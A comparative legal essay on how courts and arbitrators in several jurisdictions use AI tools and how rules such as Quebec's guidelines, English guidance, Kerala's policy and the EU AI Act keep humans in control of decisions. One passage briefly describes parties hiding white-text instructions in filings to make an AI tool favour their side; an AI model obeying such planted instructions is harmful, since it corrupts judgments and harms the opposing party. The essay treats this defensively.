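# Human control and accountability when courts and arbitrators use AI: a comparison of legal systems

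## Courts, arbitrators and the AI tools they use

AI-assisted adjudication means deciding a legal dispute with the help of an AI system while a human, the adjudicator, formally makes the decision. The adjudicator may be a judge, a tribunal member, or an arbitrator appointed by the parties. Some courts were already using machine learning to sort and search their files before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbots expanded the use of AI because any judge with a web browser could now ask for a summary or a draft, and judiciaries soon began writing rules. Nearly all of these rules keep the human responsible for the outcome, but they differ on how much the human must do to count as responsible, and many are vague about what happens when a judge does too little.

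### What an adjudicator does

A civil case starts when one side files a claim and the other side answers it. The adjudicator works out what the parties disagree about, sets a timetable, rules on which evidence to admit, and then reads or hears it. The adjudicator then performs the core judicial functions of finding facts, weighing evidence, interpreting and applying the law, exercising discretion where the law leaves a choice (such as the length of a sentence or who pays the costs), and fixing the outcome. The adjudicator usually also writes reasons, a stated justification for the decision. All this takes a great deal of preparation, and judges have long had help with it. In many courts a law clerk researches the law, summarises the file and writes a first draft that the judge then reworks. Courts and arbitrators use AI tools at much the same points in the process.

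A judge's power comes from the state, so defendants must answer a claim even if they never agreed to the court's authority, and public officials will enforce the judgment. An arbitrator's power comes from a contract in which the parties agreed, usually in advance, to send their disputes to a private tribunal of one or three people and to accept its decision, called an award. States also enforce awards. About 170 of them have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with only narrow exceptions.

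The difference matters most after a mistake. A litigant who loses in court can usually appeal, and the higher court can correct an error of law and sometimes an error of fact. A party who loses an arbitration can usually only ask a court to set the award aside, normally for a procedural defect and not an error of law. So if a judge relies on a precedent that an AI system made up, an appeal court can correct the error. If an arbitrator does the same, the loser has to show that the procedure was defective, which is harder. However, parties to an arbitration can agree in advance how much AI their tribunal may use, which litigants mostly cannot do.

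### Four kinds of tool

A statistical risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or to miss a hearing, using records of what earlier defendants did. COMPAS, a commercial product that courts in several US states have used, converts a questionnaire and a criminal record into a number from one to ten. The judge has to decide about one person, but a high number means only that people with similar answers and records reoffended more often than others.

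Some AI tools find or summarize material for courts. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) describes PretorIA, a search tool that Colombia's Constitutional Court has used since 2021. It helps staff search *tutelas*, petitions for the protection of constitutional rights, when the court selects which ones to review. PretorIA makes no decisions, but a judge may never learn of a petition that the search did not return.

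Language models that draft text do more of the judge's work. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court for non-constitutional federal law, has a system called Logos that its judges can use to produce case reports and draft decisions. The court was preparing to train the judges to use it in November 2026, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*.

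Other systems propose an outcome. The public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires has run one, Prometea, since November 2017. When a new case resembles many that the courts have already decided the same way, Prometea predicts the outcome and prepares a matching legal opinion. Prosecutors use it, but a judge with many near-identical claims could use the same method.

Brazil gives some idea of the mix of AI tools in courts, because its judicial governing body, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), has inventoried them. Its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 82 court projects that generate text, 57 that predict or classify, and 17 that do both. Across the whole inventory, 92 projects were already in regular use.

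The four kinds are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A general chatbot can search, summarise, draft and recommend in one conversation, and a model that drafts a complete judgment has to choose who wins unless the judge has already told it. The judge's request therefore matters more than the vendor's name for the product. Even sorting cases can come close to deciding them. UNESCO (2024), in its draft guidelines for courts, gives the example of VICTOR, which Brazil's Supreme Court uses to process thousands of appeals and identify those that meet the test of "general repercussion", which an appeal must pass to go any further.

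### Hallucination and automation bias

A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a court decision that does not exist. Hallucinations occur because developers train models to predict the next piece of text from patterns in earlier text. UNESCO's draft describes the result as stitching together linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning. That is a harsh account of what current models can do, but it identifies a real weakness. A model that has learned what a citation looks like can produce one with party names, court and year, whether or not the case exists, because generating text does not involve looking the case up. Training also tends to reward a confident answer over saying that the answer is unknown.

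A US federal judge surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) said that a law clerk had finished a research memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. The AI memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The judge did not know which system the clerk had used. Legal research products reduce this risk by retrieving real cases from a database and writing from those. Jaitley and colleagues point out that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a real case decided, are harder to eliminate. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. Such errors are arguably worse for a court than fake citations because they take longer to find. A clerk can check a citation in a minute, but checking a summary properly means reading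 the transcript, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. Psychologists, who studied it early on among pilots, distinguish two kinds of error. People follow a mistaken recommendation despite having better evidence in front of them, or they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A judge might sign a draft with the wrong limitation date when the right one is in the file, or might never consider a defence because the AI summary left it out. If the AI tool hallucinates and puts an error in a draft, automation bias makes the judge less likely to catch it before it enters the judgment. Fluent legal prose probably makes this worse, since lawyers are used to treating good drafting as a sign of careful work.

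### Which rules bind whom

Constitutional and human-rights guarantees of a fair trial, such as Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the due process clauses of the US Constitution, bind every court they cover and override ordinary rules. Because they predate AI, a litigant has to argue that a particular use of it took away something they protect, such as an independent tribunal or a chance to answer the case. Statutes rank below these guarantees. The most important so far is the EU AI Act, which classes as high-risk those systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts.

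Instructions from a judicial governing council rank below statute, but they bind judges because the council administers the courts and often disciplines them. Brazil's council, the CNJ, regulated AI in Resolution 332/2020, replaced that resolution with Resolution 615/2025, and amended the new text in 2026. The current version requires courts to automatically log any use of generative AI in drafting judicial documents, but judges may choose whether to mention it in the document itself (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*).

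Court guidance, which senior judges publish for their colleagues, does not have the force of law, but departing from it may look bad for a judge in a later complaint or appeal. England and Wales uses this kind of guidance, which its judiciary last updated for AI in October 2025. A year later the judiciary added a policy document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits judges to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making".

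Arbitral rules are hard to place on this scale because they bind only by agreement. Once the parties write the rules of an institution such as the International Chamber of Commerce into their contract, those rules bind both the parties and the tribunal, subject to the mandatory law of the place of arbitration.

Soft law (guidelines and charters that are not binding by themselves) is the most common kind. It includes UNESCO's Guidelines for courts, the ethical charter of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, and *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Schlegel, Thumma and colleagues, 2025), which offers its advice to American judges as general and non-technical. Soft law can become binding even if it is still called a guideline. Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary based its own guidelines on UNESCO's draft, and they require judges to disclose whether, how and with which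 tools they used AI in a decision. Arbitrators can also make a guideline binding by copying it into a procedural order.

### Why some judiciaries instruct and others advise

Countries whose judges answer to a governing council have tended to issue binding instructions on AI use, while common-law judiciaries have tended to issue guidance. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian survey of these instruments, lists council rules in Brazil and compulsory disclosure in Colombia, compared with guidance in England and Wales, New Zealand and Hong Kong.

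The most likely explanation is that each system used the kind of instrument it already had. Councils like Brazil's regularly issue resolutions on court administration and can issue one on AI through the same procedures. Common-law judges usually come to the bench in mid-career from legal practice, and they are independent even of senior colleagues. A chief justice can lead and advise them but has little authority to tell them how to prepare a judgment.

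California, a common-law jurisdiction whose Judicial Council has power to make rules of court, is an exception that partly supports this reading. The council's rule 10.430 requires any court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it, but the rule applies to judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. For adjudication, the council adopted standard 10.80, which is a recommendation and does not bind judges.

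The High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibits the use of AI for decision-making or legal reasoning and requires courts to keep an audit of every use, including how a human verified the output. Indian High Courts have constitutional control over the district courts below them, a power that most chief justices elsewhere in the common-law world would not claim. Canada has a Judicial Council, but it issued only guidelines. South Korea is a civil-law country, but its guidelines of February 2025 came from a research society within the courts. Whether anyone has the power to bind judges seems to predict the form of the rule better than the legal family does, although no one appears to have tested this systematically.

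### How many judges use AI

The best figures come from the United States. Jaitley and colleagues, a team centred on Northwestern University, listed 1,738 active federal judges and randomly sampled 502, taking the same proportion of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed the sample a five-minute questionnaire on 2 December 2025 and had received 112 replies (22.3%) when it closed on 19 December.

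Of the respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work: 22.4% used one weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. The other 38.4% had never used one. A later question about what they used AI for implied a lower figure, as 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work". These included 15 judges who had earlier reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. "Between half and three-fifths" is therefore a fairer summary than "60%", and sampling error adds about nine percentage points either way. It is also unknown how the 390 judges who did not reply would have answered. Enthusiasts may have been keener to respond, or users may have preferred to keep quiet.

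What the judges used AI for matters more to the question of control:

| Use in judicial work | Judges, for themselves |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents only two federal judges, and the questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so it is weak evidence that either judge let AI decide cases. Research was also the main use among clerks and other staff, at 39.8%, but that figure comes from the judges' reports, and several judges said they did not know. One judge reported using no AI tools but receiving research from a spouse who does use them.

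Supervision of AI use was uneven. A third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. Asked about training, 45.5% said court administrators had offered none and 15.7% were unsure. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes research by the law professor Amy Cyphert, who found that besides hallucination, judges worry about privacy and confidentiality. The survey is a year old and covers only federal judges, whereas most American judges sit in state courts.

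UNESCO's survey covers a wider and much more loosely defined group. UNESCO sent it in late 2023 to its network of "judicial operators", which includes prosecutors, lawyers and court staff as well as judges, and presented the findings in May 2024. Gutiérrez and Peralta report 563 replies from 96 countries. Of these respondents, 44% had used AI tools for work, but half of those users had done so only once or about monthly. Just 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

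UNDP, the United Nations development agency, cites the 44% as the share of judicial operators who "already use AI tools in their work", but omits the point about sporadic use. UNESCO did not draw a random sample or survey only judges, so the figure cannot represent the world's judges. The survey also dates from 2023, which makes it a poor guide to late 2026.

More recent evidence suggests that AI use is rising, at least in Latin America. Among Colombian judicial staff who enrolled in a 50-hour AI course in 2024, about a third used AI for work at the start and nearly half at the end. Over 80% of the users relied on free versions, which may pass what they type to third parties. In São Paulo, the judge Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he moved to a civil court assuming he would need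 AI to get through its caseload. He built it into his team's workflow and insists that they check everything. Brazilian judges' use of AI has since risen sharply, and only 5.5% of magistrates systematically disclose it, according to CNJ data reported in December by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Neither the Northwestern nor the UNESCO researchers set out to survey arbitrators, whose proceedings are mostly private.

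## Where assistance ends and deciding begins

Adjudicators can get help with their work, but they have to decide the case themselves. Assistance gives the adjudicator material for a judgment the adjudicator still has to make. A decision settles a question that belongs to the core judicial functions, such as which witness to believe, what a clause means, how long a sentence should be or who wins. Most cases involve many decisions before the final order, and a judge who lets a tool make one of them has delegated improperly, even if the judge alone writes the final order. Improper delegation means letting someone or something else perform a function the adjudicator must perform in person.

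The definitions are hard to apply. A ten-page summary of a 600-page transcript is material for a judgment, but whoever wrote it also decided what the judge didn't need to read. Lawmakers and courts have distinguished assistance from deciding in three ways: by the task the judge gives the tool, by the risk of the tool's intended purpose, and by how strongly the output influenced the person who formally decided.

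### Lines drawn by task

In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves to the *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle ancillary administration. Until the EU AI Act applies in full, any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts also needs the ministry's authorisation. Article 15 does not mention drafting, so a judge who decides every reserved point and then has an AI system write up the result does not clearly break it.

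Quebec's courts went into far more detail. On 31 August 2026, the heads of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts signed joint guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of the analysis in their reasons. Nor should they use it to find outside information that could sway the decision and the parties have had no chance to debate.

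The list of permitted uses is shorter and more routine. A judge may use AI to correct or translate text the judge has already written (except draft judgments), do administrative tasks, build a chronology from facts the judge has already identified, find information in a specific document, or produce a "strictly descriptive" summary. For summaries, the guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which is reporting what someone said and in what order, from normative selection, which is choosing what is relevant, decisive or credible. AI may help only with descriptive selection.

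All the guidelines are advice, whether they state that judges "should not" do something or that AI "must not" be used. The courts' press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls them recommendations.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who works on making legal documents easier to use, accepts that judges must not delegate decisions but dislikes nearly everything about the form of Quebec's guidelines. In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he argues that good guidance explains how to use a tool as well as how not to, and that this document lists only prohibitions and risks. That is a little unfair, since the guidelines name permitted uses and an optional annex gives judges an eight-step self-assessment. But he is right about how little remains once the confidentiality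 rules apply. Judges should not give a tool their draft judgments, their notes on a pending case, or anything that a statute or court order protects. They should also check parties' documents for hidden instructions before giving them to a tool. According to the annex, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. A judge may ask for a chronology of facts already identified, but those facts will usually be in the notes that must be kept from the tool.

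Shniger also calls the distinction between descriptive and normative selection unworkable, and this objection is harder to answer. Any summary leaves something out, and the tool needs some standard of what matters to choose what to omit. A summary that gave every answer one line, in order, would come close to pure description, but it would not save a judge much time. He adds that the rule wastes AI's ability to point out inconsistencies. The courts can reasonably reply that a contradiction is often a reason to doubt a witness, so a tool that looks for contradictions has already begun to assess credibility. A judge could still treat each contradiction it finds as a lead to check in the transcript, much like a point that counsel raises in argument.

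In October 2025, the Superior Court treated drafting a judgment as assistance. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, described a sandboxed trial in which some 20 of its judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deciding or deliberating. By September 2026, the court was advising judges to keep AI away from the analysis in their reasons. A controlled trial can reasonably allow more than general guidance, and the guidelines give the lack of any approved, secure tool in the four courts as one reason for caution. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the newspaper La Presse reported in March that a Quebec decision cited case law that did not exist. Both are good reasons to be careful with current tools, but they do not show that drafting is part of judging.

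England and Wales sorts tasks mainly by how well AI tools perform them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling email. It does not recommend using AI to find new law that the judge cannot verify independently, though judges may use it to remind themselves of familiar material. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. That judgment concerned the public chatbots of October 2025 and is hard to defend for the best models a year later.

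This line is based on reliability, so it should move as the tools improve, and it has begun to. In June 2026 Scottish Legal News reported that the Ministry of Justice planned to trial AI in the Crown Court for analysing case material and for legal research, which the guidance advises against in most circumstances.

The judiciary's position statement of 9 October 2026 adds a limit based on principle, which would still apply if AI tools improved. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the responsible judge's accompanying duty to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web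 access switched off. The word "displace" is open to interpretation. An AI draft that a judge reads closely and accepts might or might not displace the judge's reasoning. That depends on what the judge was thinking, which cannot be determined from the task.

In July 2025, the Kerala High Court issued India's first policy on AI use in courts, which covers the district courts under it. Clause 4.6, which SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) quotes, bars the use of AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment". The word "findings" extends the ban from the final result to each disputed fact along the way. Judges may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved, which rules out ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. PTI's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports that the policy carries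 penalties for violations.

On 3 June 2026, the AI Committee of the Supreme Court of India followed with draft rules for every court and tribunal in the country, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). The Chief Justice of India would decide when they take effect in the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would decide elsewhere, so they could apply in one state years before another. The committee took comments until 15 July. The association of advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court urged caution, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The rules were still a draft on 24 November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran described them in an article on how AI is changing Indian courts.

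The Indian draft is more favourable to AI than Quebec's guidelines. It includes a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and a principle headed "Innovation over Restraint", whereas Quebec's judges are to abstain when in doubt. Asia IP's *India's Supreme Court releases draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts* (2026) notes that the draft covers help with research and drafting. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), regulation 20 forbids using AI to reach judgments, fix sentences or determine the credibility of witnesses, and no judicial outcome may come from "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone".

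That last phrase is weaker than it looks. The draft defines algorithmic decision-making to include any output that merely informs a decision, so almost every use of AI in a case counts, but almost none counts as "alone", because a judge signs the order. Regulation 8 leaves a further gap. It requires reasonable care to verify AI output but lets the responsible officer skip verification for reasons recorded in writing. A judge could use that exception, sign the order, and formally decide a case on material that nobody checked. The separate ban on using AI to reach judgments might prevent this, depending on how the courts interpret "reach".

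### Lines drawn by risk

The EU AI Act classifies a tool by the use its maker intends. Point 8(a) of Annex III lists tools that help judges research, interpret or apply the law as high-risk, along with tools intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award does.

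High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers have duties. The provider, which develops or markets the system, must manage its risks, document it and build in logging. The deployer, which uses the system (here, usually a court), must assign competent people to oversee it. Article 14 and Spain's Instruction 2/2026 for judges explain this oversight duty in more detail. ThePrint's *AI in courts* (2026) describes the EU model as neither prohibiting AI in justice nor fully embracing it. Recital 61 also contains the sentence in the Act that comes closest to a ban on machine judges: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how courts read a regulation but do not themselves create duties.

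Some court tools escape the high-risk label. Recital 61 leaves out purely ancillary administration, such as anonymising judgments. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improve the result of work a human has already completed;
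- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it; or
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a reoffending score like COMPAS would stay high-risk.

Preparatory tasks are hard to classify. Recital 53 gives indexing and searching as examples, while Annex III lists researching facts and law as high-risk, so a legal search engine for judges fits both descriptions. The provider makes the first assessment and has a commercial reason to call its product preparatory, though it must document why. A provider could market a European copy of VICTOR, the Brazilian tool that sorts appeals, as document classification even though its sorting affects which appeals proceed.

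General chatbots leave a bigger gap. Their providers sell them for general use, so a judge who pastes a case file into one is probably using a system that nobody assessed for courts. Under article 25, a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. That might apply to a court that formally adopted a chatbot for drafting judgments, but it is doubtful that a single judge's prompt would be enough.

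None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including use in courts. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

### Lines drawn by influence

Another approach starts from what the human did with the output. In the leading case, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for an explanation and asked it to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

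The argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the bank's refusal was the only decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. It might not have applied to the bank either, since a bank employee could have taken the last step.

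The EU Court of Justice rejected this reading in Case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. The Court of Justice was also worried that the rejected reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would deny having made the decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

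The same reasoning applies fairly well to courts. If judges in one city detained nearly every defendant with a risk score of eight or more, the score would effectively decide who was detained. Only a pattern across cases could show this, because in a single case a judge who considered everything and agreed with the score looks the same as one who never questioned it. SCHUFA also concerned a private contract and a probability score, so applying it to a judge's use of a draft or a summary requires an argument by analogy.

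Data-protection law only partly constrains courts. The GDPR covers civil and administrative courts, and Directive 2016/680 has a similar rule for criminal justice. But Article 55(3) of the GDPR prevents data-protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. The Court of Justice read that phrase broadly in 2022, applying it to a court's decision to let journalists see case documents. A litigant would therefore have to complain to the courts or to a special body within the judiciary. National law can also authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards. And the GDPR protects only individuals, so it does little for the companies that bring most commercial arbitrations.

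France has had its own rule since 1978. Now article 47 of the country's data-protection statute, it provides that no court decision involving an assessment of a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. Article 47 forbids other decisions only if automated processing is their *sole* basis, but its clause on courts omits "sole", so a sentence based on a personality score would arguably be unlawful even if a judge signed it. The clause is otherwise much narrower than its usual description as a ban on automated justice, and would not affect an AI system that drafts a ruling on a disputed invoice.

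### The law-clerk argument

Judges have long used drafts by human assistants, and this suggests a simple defence of AI drafting:

1. Judges may use drafts that their law clerks write.
2. AI drafts are like clerks' drafts in every way that matters.
3. So judges may use AI drafts.

The premise about clerks is true in many courts, but the practice has limits, and a South African case shows where they are. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with some forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical business with the help of an assistant, Dario Milo. The parties agreed to the assistant and to pay 300 rand an hour for his time, but they never settled exactly what he would do. The sellers lost their claims and asked the courts to set the award aside, at first only because of what they called gross mistakes. After Reynolds's fee schedules revealed how much work Milo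 had done on the award, they also complained that the decision was really Milo's.

In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the sellers' claim that the arbitrator, Reynolds, had delegated his decision to his assistant, Milo. The court held that an arbitrator may use an assistant but may not delegate the decision, and that the ultimate question is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The evidence supported Reynolds: he had discussed the merits with Milo throughout and had told him the intended result before Milo began to write. Reynolds then disagreed with parts of the draft, disliked its structure, and spent 15 hours considering, discussing and rewriting it. The sellers had no contrary evidence and relied only on inferences from the fee schedules.

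The court relied on the parties' agreement to an assistant and on Reynolds's own work, not on a general custom of using clerks. It remarked that the other side's affidavits about what judges' clerks do in the United States had served no purpose in deciding the appeal. It added that, without agreement, an assistant should not do anything that might encroach on an arbitrator's normal functions. The premise should therefore be the narrower one that adjudicators may use someone else's draft if they have first formed a view and then test the draft against it. In arbitration, the parties must also have agreed, expressly or by implication, to that kind of help, and agreement to a human assistant probably does not cover an AI one.

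The premise that AI drafts are similar has more problems, although some common objections to it are weak. One objection is that AI makes mistakes, but clerks do too, and a strong model may well make fewer than a tired clerk. Another objection is that an AI system does not know what the judge thinks, but a judge can type in the intended result and the reasons for it, which is roughly what Reynolds gave Milo in conversation. A saved record of those prompts would be better evidence of who decided than a fee schedule.

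Other differences between clerks and AI systems are harder to get around. A clerk owes the judge a duty of confidence and can be dismissed for breaking it, while a public chatbot may disclose whatever the judge types. A party can also hide instructions in a filing, using white text that human readers can't see, to make an AI system favour its side. The English guidance and the Quebec guidelines both address this danger, which has no close equivalent with clerks. One model may also draft for hundreds of judges, so a slant in how it reads a statute would recur in hundreds of judgments, whereas clerks make different mistakes from one another. Approved tools can fix the confidentiality problem and reduce the risk from hidden text, but they make the last problem worse because an approved list pushes more judges towards the same few products.

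AI's speed also makes it much easier to skip the condition that protected Reynolds. Milo's draft took long enough for Reynolds to make a trip to Cape Town, but AI can produce one in minutes, before the judge has formed any view. The technology doesn't require judges to ask for a draft that early, but a judge with a heavy caseload has every reason to do so.

Milo, now a partner at a Johannesburg law firm, has applied the case to AI himself. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) would allow judges to use AI for research, summaries, editing and "possibly drafting support", provided they verify the output. He expects courts to set aside awards by arbitrators who effectively hand the decision to an AI tool, as the Cour supérieure du Québec did in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (April 2026). His caution about drafting seems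 about right. The clerk argument, once repaired, supports AI drafts under the conditions that made Milo's own draft acceptable, but not asking for a draft before thinking about the case.

### Three cases near the line

The tests give different results for three ways of working that a busy judge might easily adopt. The AI Act column shows the results for a tool built for courts, assuming the Act's duties are already in force.

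| | Quebec | England and Wales | EU AI Act | Influence on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides, then AI writes the reasons | Advised against | No specific rule; AI must not displace judicial reasoning | Probably high-risk | None on the outcome at first sight |
| AI drafts, then the judge edits | Advised against | No specific rule; the judge must verify the draft | High-risk | Depends on what the judge thought beforehand |
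| AI summarises a record the judge does not read | Advised against, because the judge must check the source | Contrary to guidance, because the judge must read the documents | Possibly exempt as preparatory | Strong |

Kerala's ban on using AI "to arrive at" a judgment does not clearly apply when the judge decides the case first and AI then writes the reasons. But judges also test a decision by writing the reasons for it. American judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" because no argument supports the result that felt right at the hearing, so they change the result. A judge who leaves the writing to a language model loses that warning, because the model will produce fluent reasons for either side. The published reasons may also not be the ones the judge acted on. Quebec's stricter approach makes sense here, at least where the law is unclear or the evidence conflicts. The objection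 to AI-written reasons is much weaker for an uncontested debt claim, where the reasons hardly vary from one case to the next.

A judge who edits an AI draft is in the same position as in the Reynolds case, with the AI in Milo's place. Whether the judge reached a view before reading the draft matters more than how much the judge edits. A judge who already has a view can see where the draft departs from it, while one who starts from the draft may change every second sentence without considering the opposite result. The optional annex to the Cour supérieure du Québec guidelines prompts judges to check that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. A dated note of a few lines would be enough, and it would give an appeal court better evidence than the judge's word. *SCHUFA* points to a different kind of evidence, the share of drafts in which the judge changed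 the result. A judge who signed 400 AI drafts without changing any outcome would need to explain why, unless the cases were all easy.

Relying on an AI summary without reading the record is the worst of the three cases, although summarising looks like the most modest task. The judge knows only the facts that the summary kept, so a witness whom the AI system left out has no effect on the decision. Classifying AI use by task alone would not reveal this problem, because Quebec permits descriptive summaries and the English guidance lists summarising as potentially useful. Both address it through a separate duty. Quebec's judges must check generated content against the recording, transcript or document, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they "must always read the underlying documents". The AI Act might not address the problem at all, because a provider may treat a summariser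 as preparatory without knowing whether a particular judge will open the file. Under the influence test, the same summary is assistance if the judge has read the transcript and wants help finding a passage again, but close to a decision if the judge has not read it.

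## What effective human control requires

Human control is effective when the adjudicator can understand, check, reject and replace an AI output, and does so where needed. A judge's signature on an order proves only formal control, meaning that a person with the legal power to decide adopted the text. It does not show whether the judge read the whole file or only an AI summary of it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to an automated process does not in itself improve outcomes, and that nobody should use the human to deflect blame for what the system does. The warning applies to courts because a judge who signs an AI draft without a real chance to check it takes responsibility for its errors, but the losing party gets no more protection than if the software had issued the judgment directly.

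### Five conditions

For control to be effective, the judge needs competence, access to the underlying material, enough time, and the authority to reject the output. Other people also need some record that the judge checked it.

Competence is partly legal and partly technical. A judge who knows the law on limitation periods will notice a wrong date in a draft, whoever wrote it. But the judge cannot tell from legal knowledge alone that a tool skips scanned handwriting, or that its case-law database is three months out of date.

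Access means that the judge can trace each statement in the output to the document, recording or precedent behind it. If a draft finding that a tenant admitted receiving a notice includes the transcript page number, the judge can check it in a minute instead of searching the whole record. The judge also needs the complete file, because source links lead only to material the tool used.

Of the conditions for effective control, time to review is the easiest to lose. A judge who receives 20 drafts in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, even with no hearings, and nobody can read a long transcript in that time. Courts adopt AI tools largely to save time, and some of the saving may come from judges checking less. If a court raises its targets to match the speed of AI drafting, judges lose the time for review, even if the court's AI policy requires it.

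Judges nearly always have the legal authority to reject a draft, but doing so can still bring extra work or scrutiny. A judge who has to explain every departure from the software, or who appears in a report on unusual decisions, has a reason to accept the draft, and that reason is stronger for a junior judge hoping for promotion.

A record helps an appeal court or a disciplinary body tell whether a judge exercised effective control or merely signed. If a log shows that a judge opened a 40-page draft at 10:02 and signed it at 10:05, almost certainly nobody checked it. A log showing an hour between opening and signing proves much less, since the judge may have spent that time on something else. Detailed logs also let whoever holds them monitor how judges deliberate, so a short note by the judge saying what was checked may be the better record.

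Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. An expert judge who has the full file but only two minutes to read it cannot properly check the AI's output.

### Article 14 and an AI-drafted judgment

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed statutory account of human oversight. Article 14 lists five things that a high-risk system will have to enable its human overseers to do once the postponed duties apply (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*).

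Software that drafts judgments is almost certainly covered. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes it as high-risk even for small claims and undisputed payment orders, because the draft is so close to the decision. A provider can't avoid the duties by promising that a judge will review everything, because human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The Act does require human involvement once a system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

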